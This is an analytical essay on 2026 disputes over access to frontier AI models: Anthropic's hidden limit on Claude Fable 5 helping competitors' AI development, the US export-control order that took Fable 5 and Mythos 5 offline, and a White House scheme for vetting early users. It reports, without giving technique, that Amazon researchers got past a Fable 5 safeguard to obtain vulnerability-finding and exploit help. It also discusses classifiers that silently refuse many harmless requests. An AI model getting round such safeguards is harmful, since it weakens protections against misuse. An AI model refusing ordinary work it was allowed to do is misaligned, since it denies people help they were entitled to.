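Goldman's (2026) *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* reports that objections began within hours of the release and that some came from safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate safety concerns to justify monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, objected that the limit would hinder people developing AI for cancer or Alzheimer's research. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the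 most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that others worried academics could no longer benchmark the model reliably.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, made the most detailed case in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He found the blocks on hacking and biology frustrating but consistent, and within Anthropic's rights. He asked why Anthropic had not built the same kind of classifier for frontier development if it thought that was dangerous too. He concluded that this limit had more to do with protecting the company's lead. He also argued that the few people affected matter a great deal, because they spread understanding of AI beyond the leading companies.

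Anthropic's wish to launch quickly is a partial answer to Lambert's question. But the company backed down late on 10 June, the day after the release, and promised a visible version that week, so the technical obstacles cannot have been great. It apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice to the user, and developers using the API would get a reason for each refusal.

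The restriction itself remained. Anthropic warned that making it visible would mean more false positives, so the restriction probably now affects more than 0.03% of traffic. The revised Anthropic *System Card* (2026) gives no new estimate. Lambert praised the quick change but said it did not fully restore trust. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals.

### The limit since June

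The limit still applies to Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists it with Fable 5 and 5.1, and says that flagged requests about frontier development now go to Opus 5. Its examples of restricted work are training infrastructure, chip design and writing kernels (the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip) for "certain non-standard chips".

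Anthropic has also started charging for these refusals. In June, customers paid nothing for a request that the classifier stopped before the model produced any output. According to the current version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, they now pay for such refusals if they concern frontier development or biology, but not if they concern hacking. Anthropic says the charge is meant to deter large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards, and that it applies only in categories with few false positives.

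Anthropic relaxed other limits over the same period. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August but still barred work in areas such as virology. Fable 5.1, released in September, lets any user look for vulnerabilities in source code. The contrast with the limits on frontier development is weaker evidence of motive than it looks, because Anthropic relaxed the biology blocks to reduce false positives and says its frontier-development classifier produces few.

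The verification programmes are better evidence because they are open to biologists and security teams, but Anthropic's help pages describe no such programme for AI developers, however careful they are.

### Whether Anthropic applies its reason to itself

Anthropic's system card raises the concerns that the model could speed up AI development as a whole and that it could help developers build systems as dangerous as Anthropic's own without comparable safeguards. The company says it is unsure how serious the first risk is. After the backlash, a spokesperson added a national security reason, telling Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, that the safeguards also protect the lead of the United States and its allies in chips and the software that runs them. The restriction on kernels for unusual chips fits this reason more closely than the original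 two.

The concern about overall pace should also apply to Anthropic, since a frontier company advances the frontier when it speeds up. But there is no sign that Anthropic slows its own use of the model for the same work. Its system card for Mythos 5 includes research on a new way of steering models among its examples of internal use. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the newer model's ability to accelerate Anthropic's AI research as "in line with current trends". Anthropic measures this acceleration and treats it as a possible danger, but neither document describes a limit on staff like the one on customers.

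Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group fast.ai, proposed the opposite rule. The company with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else could. This would narrow the leader's advantage, but a close competitor using the leader's model would soon overtake it and move the frontier again, so Howard was wrong that the frontier would by definition stand still. The proposal is more useful as a test of motive, because a company concerned only about the pace of AI progress would at least consider restricting itself.

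thezvi notices another inconsistency. In June Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its senior researchers and had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress. Yet it considered the same model helpful enough to keep away from competitors. The two positions are compatible, since a tool can be useful to a rival long before it doubles anyone's speed. But Anthropic evidently set a much lower bar for restricting other developers than for declaring its own research a serious risk.

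If Anthropic's safeguards really are better, the concern about weaker safeguards gives it a reason to treat itself differently, but doesn't explain why the limit covers every other developer. Google and OpenAI also test their models for dangerous abilities, and a university group studying training methods may never release a powerful model. Anthropic could reply that it has no practical way to inspect other developers' safeguards, and that a company deciding which of its competitors are responsible enough to use its product would raise other problems. An outside body could make that judgement, but Anthropic has not proposed one for this purpose.

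Commercial advantage explains the breadth of the limit more easily. The revised system card refers to the original version as "competitive use safeguards" in a heading, though that may only be what engineers called the project. thezvi regards both motives as legitimate and thinks Anthropic probably had both, which seems the most likely reading. The limit is therefore stronger evidence for the control explanation than the blocks on hacking are, but only for a mild form of it, in which a company protects its lead over competitors. Those competitors can still use Opus 5, and the largest have frontier models of their own. The limit is a greater burden on researchers who have no such model.

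### Windsurf and OpenAI in 2025

Anthropic had restricted competitors before, without giving a safety reason. In June 2025 it cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. Windsurf made a popular programming tool, and OpenAI was reportedly about to buy the company for around $3 billion. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said that Anthropic had given less than five days' notice and that Windsurf had wanted to pay for the full capacity. Users could still connect their own Anthropic accounts, but Windsurf had to find other suppliers quickly.

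Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for the company to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to save it for lasting partnerships. OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through in July. After Google had hired Mohan, another start-up, Cognition, bought what remained of Windsurf, which promptly regained full access to Claude. This suggests that ownership mattered more than the shortage of computing power, though the shortage may well have been real.

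Around the end of July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools through the API and was comparing it with its own models on coding, writing and safety. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had also been using Claude's coding tools before GPT-5 launched, in breach of Anthropic's terms of service. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models was standard in the industry, and that it was disappointed because Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. In late August the two companies published the results of safety tests they had run on each other's models.

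Anthropic cut off Windsurf because of who was going to own it, and later cut off OpenAI over what Anthropic said OpenAI's staff were doing. For the OpenAI cutoff, Anthropic could at least cite a rule it had already published, and it still allowed safety testing. Neither cutoff is much evidence of an attempt to monopolise a dangerous capability, since OpenAI had comparable models and Windsurf could buy from other developers. But they show that Anthropic was willing to withhold Claude for competitive reasons a year before Fable 5, which makes a competitive motive for the later limit easier to believe.

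### Contract terms against building competitors

The rule Anthropic used against OpenAI is common. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from using its services to build a competing product, including by training competing AI models. In 2025 OpenAI's terms barred customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, and Google had a similar rule for developers using Gemini. Meta's licence for its open-weight model Llama 2 forbade using it to improve other language models. Meta relaxed this restriction in 2024 with Llama 3.1.

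A ban on using output to develop a competing model is aimed mainly at distillation, while a ban on using the service to build a competitor can also cover an engineer who asks for help fixing a training program. Fable 5's classifier enforces something close to the broader ban, although Anthropic says it does not affect the vast majority of AI research.

Legal scholars doubt that courts would enforce such clauses. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argue that copyright mostly does not cover a model's weights or output, so a developer may have little to license. They expect clauses against competition to be even harder to enforce than clauses against harmful uses. At the time, they knew of no developer that had gone to court over its terms, although some had suspended accounts.

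Competition law does not help an excluded rival much either. American courts generally let a company choose its customers, even when it turns away a competitor. The main exception comes from the Supreme Court's 1985 *Aspen Skiing* decision, which concerned a monopolist that ended a profitable arrangement with a smaller rival. Windsurf's situation looks a little like that, but Anthropic was not a monopolist. European law places more duties on dominant companies, though a complainant would first have to show that Anthropic was dominant. In July 2024 the competition authorities of the United States, Britain and the European Union issued a general joint warning that AI companies with market power might use it to exclude others, but they did not rule on clauses like these.

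A classifier lets a developer enforce its terms without going to court. To win a lawsuit, Anthropic would have to persuade a judge that the clause was valid and that the customer had broken it. Fable's classifier checks every request and can refuse it within moments, and a customer who thinks a refusal was a mistake has to complain to Anthropic.

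## The June 2026 export-control order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, two days after Anthropic backed down over the hidden limit in Fable 5, the US Commerce Department barred the company from giving foreigners access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the order 18 days after issuing it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

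### From release to recall

Officials were already uneasy about who had access to Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, that Anthropic wanted to add to Project Glasswing. Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut that company off when the government asked. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House says it threatened export controls to get the company removed, while a source close to Anthropic says Anthropic acted without such a threat. The National Security Agency was reportedly pressing for emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out.

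Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. It says the government had explicitly approved the release of Fable 5. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company for the weaker claim that officials knew of the plan and did not object.

On Thursday Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, an Anthropic investor, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had got past one of Fable 5's safeguards. Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning.

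The two sides disagree about much of what happened on Friday 12 June. Officials say they spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. The source close to Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m. Washington time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat that it did not explain. They also disagree about whether Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was away at a wellness retreat.

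Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes the letter's central sentence, which required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, including its own foreign employees. By about 10 p.m. both models were offline, though older Claude models still worked.

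Anthropic's technical staff met officials over the following days, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the list at over 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. The two sides were still negotiating on the evening of 18 June, the date some web pages give for its return.

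### The legal basis

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules. New rules usually take time because the public can comment on a draft, but BIS can act immediately by sending a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. A public rule often follows.

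Lutnick cited two powers. One allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The other, in section 4817 of the U.S. Code, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

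Neither power fits the order well. The first concerns spies in a few countries, but the order also covered ordinary people in other countries, such as Norway. The second applies to technologies that the government has already identified as emerging, through a process that includes public comment. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two House Democrats and two House Republicans asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process. In July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). The lack of review explains why the order could go out so quickly, but not how the models came to count as an identified technology.

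The order applied to people inside the United States through the deemed-export rule. Under Bureau of Industry and Security regulations, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Showing controlled blueprints to a German engineer in San Francisco, for example, counts as exporting them to Germany. The bureau's *Deemed exports* guidance exempts permanent US residents and naturalised citizens, so Anthropic's description of the order as covering "any foreign national" was a little too broad. A German engineer with a green card could lawfully have kept using Fable 5, but one on a temporary work visa could not.

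The rule also created problems for Anthropic's American customers. Greenberg Traurig warned that a company's foreign employees might unknowingly use Fable 5 through internal tools that passed requests to it. A business therefore could not be sure it was complying just by checking who had a Claude account.

It is much less clear that using a model counts as an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release* defines a release as an inspection that reveals technology or source code to a foreign person, or an exchange of either. Someone using Fable 5 sees its answers but not its weights or code. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that these opinions are still on the BIS website. In January 2026 the House passed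 a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS does not already have it.

The department could reply that access transfers part of the technology, because users can distil a model from its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters by comparing distillation to reverse-engineering ordinary software. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can work back from it to the source code. If the possibility of reverse engineering does not make sharing object code a controlled release, the possibility of distillation probably does not make access to a model one either.

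*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers the order's legal basis at least plausible. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items, so an answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon might qualify. This argument would justify blocking such answers, but it would justify blocking the whole model only if Anthropic's safeguards could not stop them, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

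Export law applies most naturally to a model's weights, since they are the technology itself. But Anthropic keeps the weights on its own servers, so a control on them would have affected few people besides its foreign staff. The Biden administration issued a rule in January 2025 that would have put some weights on the control list. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, saying it would have stifled American innovation, and so had no such rule to use against Anthropic a year later.

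Legion LegalTech, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order on 23 June (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No court ruled on the order, so the government can use the same legal theory again.

### What Amazon's researchers found

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the most detailed public account. After getting past the safeguard, the researchers had Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

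If those results are right, the marginal risk was close to zero. Lutnick's letter warned about Chinese military intelligence, which could have gotten the same help from a Chinese model.

Anthropic also says its safeguards were blocking such ordinary work because its classifiers, which are meant to stop clearly harmful and doubtful requests, also stop many that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls these probably harmless requests a safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. It says the researchers got the model to answer requests within this margin but did not reach any of the abilities that make Mythos dangerous.

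Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but the conclusion has some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the report when Anthropic shared it with her, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with what the report contained. Anthropic also says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order.

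The administration described the bypass as far more serious. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said it made a cyberweapon operable, and that officials acted reluctantly after Amodei refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic denies that the company refused. FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos. Anthropic's account contradicts this claim, and the officials quoted in the article gave no technical evidence for it.

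One official made a better argument, telling Axios that other companies' models were not comparable threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. On this view, the danger depends less on what the researchers extracted than on what the safeguards were holding back, and a small gap in them is a reason to look for bigger ones. That would certainly have justified an urgent inspection, but it is a weaker argument for a recall, because Anthropic had said at launch that people would find narrow ways around the safeguards, and the government had let the release go ahead.

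### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, at the cost of refusing more harmless programming requests. The government also obtained promises that had little to do with this flaw. According to DW, which cites a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to:

- look for security risks and address them on its own initiative;
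- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

Anthropic published a longer list of commitments on the day the controls ended. It will give government testers expanded early access, with help from Anthropic staff, to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security and to those models' safeguards. It will notify officials of significant jailbreaks and show them its reports on malicious users before publishing them. It will also set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and work with the government and other companies towards a voluntary industry standard. Anthropic had been doing some of this for nearly two years.

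Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls. Anthropic also continued to consult the government about Mythos 5 after the company no longer needed a licence. On 30 June it said it was still coordinating with officials to restore access for the rest of its American and foreign Glasswing partners.

### Testing the two explanations

The safety and control explanations predict somewhat different things about an order like this one:

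| Feature of the order | If the aim is safety | If the aim is control |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Covers every model with the dangerous ability, and no more users than necessary | Covers the companies or users that the government wants power over |
| Notice | Short, but with the details the developer needs to make repairs | Short, with few details |
| Evidence | Shows that the model gives help that others do not | Thin or secret |
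| Duration | Ends when the developer fixes the flaw | Lasts, or ends in return for lasting influence |

The safety explanation does badly on breadth. The order covered one company's models, although Jassy had raised concerns about everyone's and weaker models could do what the researchers had shown. It also barred a British hospital from using Fable 5 while leaving an American criminal legally free to do so. (Two weeks later OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request, so Anthropic was not the only target for long.)

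Some of this breadth came from the use of export law, which concerns foreigners' access. Officials who wanted both models offline that day may have had no other quick way to require this. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States has no proportionate remedies for a flaw in a frontier model, so it falls back on emergency controls and private pressure.

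The earlier quarrel over Anthropic's foreign partners explains why the order included Mythos 5 much better than the tool does. Amazon's researchers had got past a safeguard on Fable 5, but Anthropic had already lifted the hacking safeguards for Mythos 5's users, so the report revealed nothing new about what those users could do. On 26 June the government got what it had lacked in that quarrel, a list of partners that it approved itself. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a letter in which Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Keeping Mythos from a partner with links to Chinese intelligence would be a good safety measure, but officials could have taken it without Amazon's report and without restricting Fable 5.

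The short notice is harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. A government worried mainly about a flaw would want to tell everything it knew to the one company able to fix it. But Amazon had already told Anthropic about the bypass, and the accounts of that day's calls conflict too much for the notice to be strong evidence either way.

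The control explanation's prediction about evidence held. Kessler told the committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, and pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that does such work. The order came only a day after Jassy's call, so officials had very little time to evaluate the bypass and may have relied mostly on what they already knew about Mythos. Governments often keep security evidence secret for good reasons, so the secrecy is a rather weak sign of control, and the results from weaker models are stronger evidence.

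The best evidence for the safety explanation is that the controls ended after Anthropic had built the new classifier, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide. If the government had wanted to reserve these models for Americans, it could have stopped after approving the American list on 26 June. But the promises about future models also fit the control explanation, since they give officials influence over releases that the bypass did not affect.

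Anger at Anthropic may explain some of what neither motive explains. The company was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Officials complained to reporters about Anthropic's attitude at least as much as about its software. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that if nobody could make the model impossible to jailbreak, the answer might be for Anthropic to change its attitude.

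Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who had also criticised Fable 5's hidden limit, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. The security researcher Peter Girnus blamed Anthropic's own publicity, arguing that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it.

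Most likely, officials had a real but small security worry about Fable 5 and a larger one about who was getting Mythos, and did not trust Anthropic to deal with either. There is little sign that they wanted the models for the government alone. They did gain more power over future releases, whether or not anyone had planned it. When a congressman asked in July how the government could make the next developer cooperate with the voluntary testing scheme in the president's executive order of 2 June, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal".

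## The White House and the choice of early users

The voluntary scheme that the congressman asked Kessler about lets the federal government help choose who uses a new model first. In April 2026 Anthropic chose its early users alone, and some federal agencies were asking the company for access. By July, federal officials were reportedly approving the early customers of both Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Opposition to a larger Glasswing

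When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, agencies that wanted the model did not know whether they could use it, because the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that the Office of Management and Budget told agencies it was looking into the question while the White House discussed terms with Anthropic. The National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks into foreign networks and defends American ones, had access by the end of the month.

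Anthropic then proposed adding roughly 70 organisations to the 50 or so in Project Glasswing, and the White House objected. The Wall Street Journal first reported this, as quoted in Political Wire's *White House Opposes Plan to Expand Access to Mythos* (2026), and an administration official confirmed it to Bloomberg. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*, officials feared misuse and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without degrading service to the federal government, including the NSA. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* adds that David Sacks and others thought Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors, and that its new supplier deals would take time to help.

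The fear of misuse had some basis. A few unauthorised users from a private online forum got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, and each new member could also leak access. The worry about computing power comes closer to fitting the control explanation, since officials were treating other defenders as competitors for a scarce service. But they wanted priority rather than sole use, and they soon gave way. By early June the administration had approved 111 additional organisations, more than the number it had first opposed.

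By then, however, Anthropic was submitting its list to officials. No published rule required it to.

### The executive order of 2 June

The government had meanwhile been arranging to see new models earlier. In May the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Companies cooperated partly to avoid "more draconian steps", according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). A draft executive order that month would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows 30 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

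President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Its third section, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told several departments to build a testing scheme within 60 days:

| Part of the scheme | What the order provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Classified benchmarking | Tests of a model's hacking ability. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models are "covered frontier models" | The threshold, and how much developers learn about their results |
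| Government access | Developers can give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners" | How long the partners then have the model before the public does |
| Trusted partners | Developers can "collaborate with the Federal Government to select" them | Who qualifies, and who decides if the two sides disagree |
| No mandatory licensing | Nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit for new models | Whether officials may demand a licence under some other law |

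Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the partners, not before public release as news reports often say. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have a model before the public does, so a developer could follow the scheme exactly and still keep a model from the public for many months.

The licensing clause is also narrower than it sounds, because it covers only that section of the order. When the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get an export licence ten days later, it relied on a separate law. The law firm WilmerHale correctly notes in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that the order itself gives officials no veto and leaves the timing of a release to the developer. The firm also expects that the voluntary terms may be added to government purchasing rules and contracts. Ropes & Gray similarly warns in *Trump's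 AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that companies could come to feel obliged to follow the scheme.

Ropes & Gray calls it a significant choice to put an intelligence agency in charge of evaluating commercial AI. The NSA probably knows more than any other agency about what foreign hackers can already do, so it is well placed to judge how much risk a model adds. But it also attacks other countries' systems, and for up to a month it could have a model that excels at finding ways into them while almost nobody outside the developer has one. The order calls for rules on confidentiality and on how the government may use a model during that time, but leaves the scheme's designers to write them.

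Another part of the order would spread access more widely. It directs the Department of Homeland Security to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Few of these organisations would come near the 100 million people that Anthropic cited for most Glasswing members, so giving officials some role in choosing early users could make the choice fairer.

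An applicant that officials leave out has little recourse. Like most executive orders, this one creates no rights enforceable in court, so the company cannot sue under it.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI had a new model ready before the scheme existed. On 26 June it announced the GPT-5.6 family: the flagship Sol and two cheaper models, Terra and Luna. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company had shown officials its plans and the models' abilities, and would begin with a small group of trusted partners at the officials' request. Constantin (2026) puts the number of partners at about 20 in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*. OpenAI did not name them at the time.

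Accounts differ on how much say the government had. In its announcement, OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information, as cited in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026). Altman's version is probably closer to the truth, because the public announcement had to avoid annoying the officials whose approval OpenAI needed, though he might have found it convenient to blame Washington for a delay. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by AsiaOne, also describes the customers as approved by the administration.

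In the same announcement, OpenAI objected to such a process becoming the "long-term default", arguing that it keeps the best tools from the public, cyber defenders and partners abroad. The company went along with the process because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks.

The security case for caution with Sol was reasonable. On ExploitBench, a test of exploit-writing, Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. In OpenAI's own tests, Sol identified flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an exploit, but it did not put together a complete attack unaided, so it fell short of the "Critical" level in the company's safety framework.

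The case is weaker for Terra. OpenAI said it performed about as well as GPT-5.5, which the public already had, and cost half as much. The announcement doesn't make clear whether officials asked for the whole family to wait or OpenAI preferred to launch the three models together.

The public got Sol on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Quartz (2026) reports that the administration had approved the broad release, and that Altman named Commerce Secretary Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as participants. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns and OpenAI dealt with them.

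The thirteen-day delay was well under the 63 days for which Anthropic chose to keep Mythos-class models from the public, and it ended once officials were satisfied, as the safety explanation predicts. But the review does not explain why officials needed to approve individual customers, since CAISI could have tested Sol regardless of who was using it. Keeping the group small limits the damage if a test finds a problem, but a cap on the number of users would do that just as well. Officials may have been checking for foreign ties, as they had with the South Korean company in Project Glasswing. Because the names and the criteria are both secret, outsiders cannot distinguish such checks from favouritism.

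Trump's allies also disagreed about the policy. Sacks had defended the export controls on Anthropic, but Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that after the request to OpenAI he warned against restricting access to the best American models. This public disagreement is some evidence against a settled plan to concentrate control.

### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the June order had called for. Under the system the White House (2026) described, companies and agencies report vulnerabilities, and the government helps confirm them, decide which are most urgent and get patches out. The Treasury, the Pentagon and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) are involved. One aim is to stop different teams from scanning the same code.

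This is a sensible response to the backlog of unrepaired Glasswing findings. The announcement contains nothing about approving the users of AI models.

Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now dictating who got frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The government would have to approve the partner lists for Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme. According to Quartz (2026), CNBC attributed to one person the more specific claim that Gold Eagle would decide which partners got new models. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that participation is voluntary.

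The official denied approving releases, but CNBC's sources were talking about lists of early users, so the denial does not contradict the main claim. Other evidence also supports that claim. Lutnick had approved the list for Mythos 5 in June, Altman had told his staff much the same about Sol, and the executive order gives the government a part in selecting partners.

The claim about Gold Eagle is less well supported. It comes from one person and does not match the order, which puts the clearinghouse in one section and the selection of partners in another. The two could be connected in practice, since people trying to prevent duplicate scans would want to know who has the best scanners. But the same officials might just be doing both jobs.

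The Next Web concludes that the government has acquired "de facto distribution authority" over frontier AI without any legislation. This somewhat overstates the situation in July. Fable 5 and Sol were both open to the public by then, so officials had influenced only who got early access to those models and for how long. The description fits Mythos 5 better, because on 9 July it was still limited to a narrow set of American organisations, even though Lutnick had withdrawn the last export controls on 30 June.

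Participation is voluntary in the sense that no law requires it. But OpenAI agreed to the limits on Sol two weeks after the government had forced Anthropic's newest models offline, and very likely took that into account.

### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the testing framework. It did not release the document, the tests or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The next day, its staff went through the framework with selected companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that officials did not intend to publish it at all.

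People briefed on the meetings described some of the contents to reporters for Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*:

- A covered frontier model is a closed one with state-of-the-art abilities that also poses national security risks. The framework defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" clearly.
- During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it.
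- Various officials carry out the review, with no single office in charge.
- Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their public form, in preference to early versions.

The definition gives officials more discretion than the June order did, because "national security risks" could include almost anything. The order tied the label to hacking ability, which the NSA was to measure. Spreading the review across several offices may prevent one official from abusing it, but it will also make it harder for a company to know who is responsible for an unwelcome answer.

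The preference for nearly finished models has a different drawback. A developer's staff may have been using a model for weeks or months before it reaches that stage, as Anthropic's staff did with Mythos Preview. Officials who see only the final version learn little about how the company has been using it.

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports the exemption for open models, which is strange as a safety measure. Publishing weights is irreversible, so a check before release would be more useful for an open model than for a closed one. The exemption is also strange if the aim is control, because officials trying to keep a capability in few hands would worry most about models that anyone can download. Politics may explain it better than safety or control. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia and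 an advocate of open models, had met Trump and Lutnick the week before the briefing, and Nvidia staff attended the meetings.

### The trusted partners

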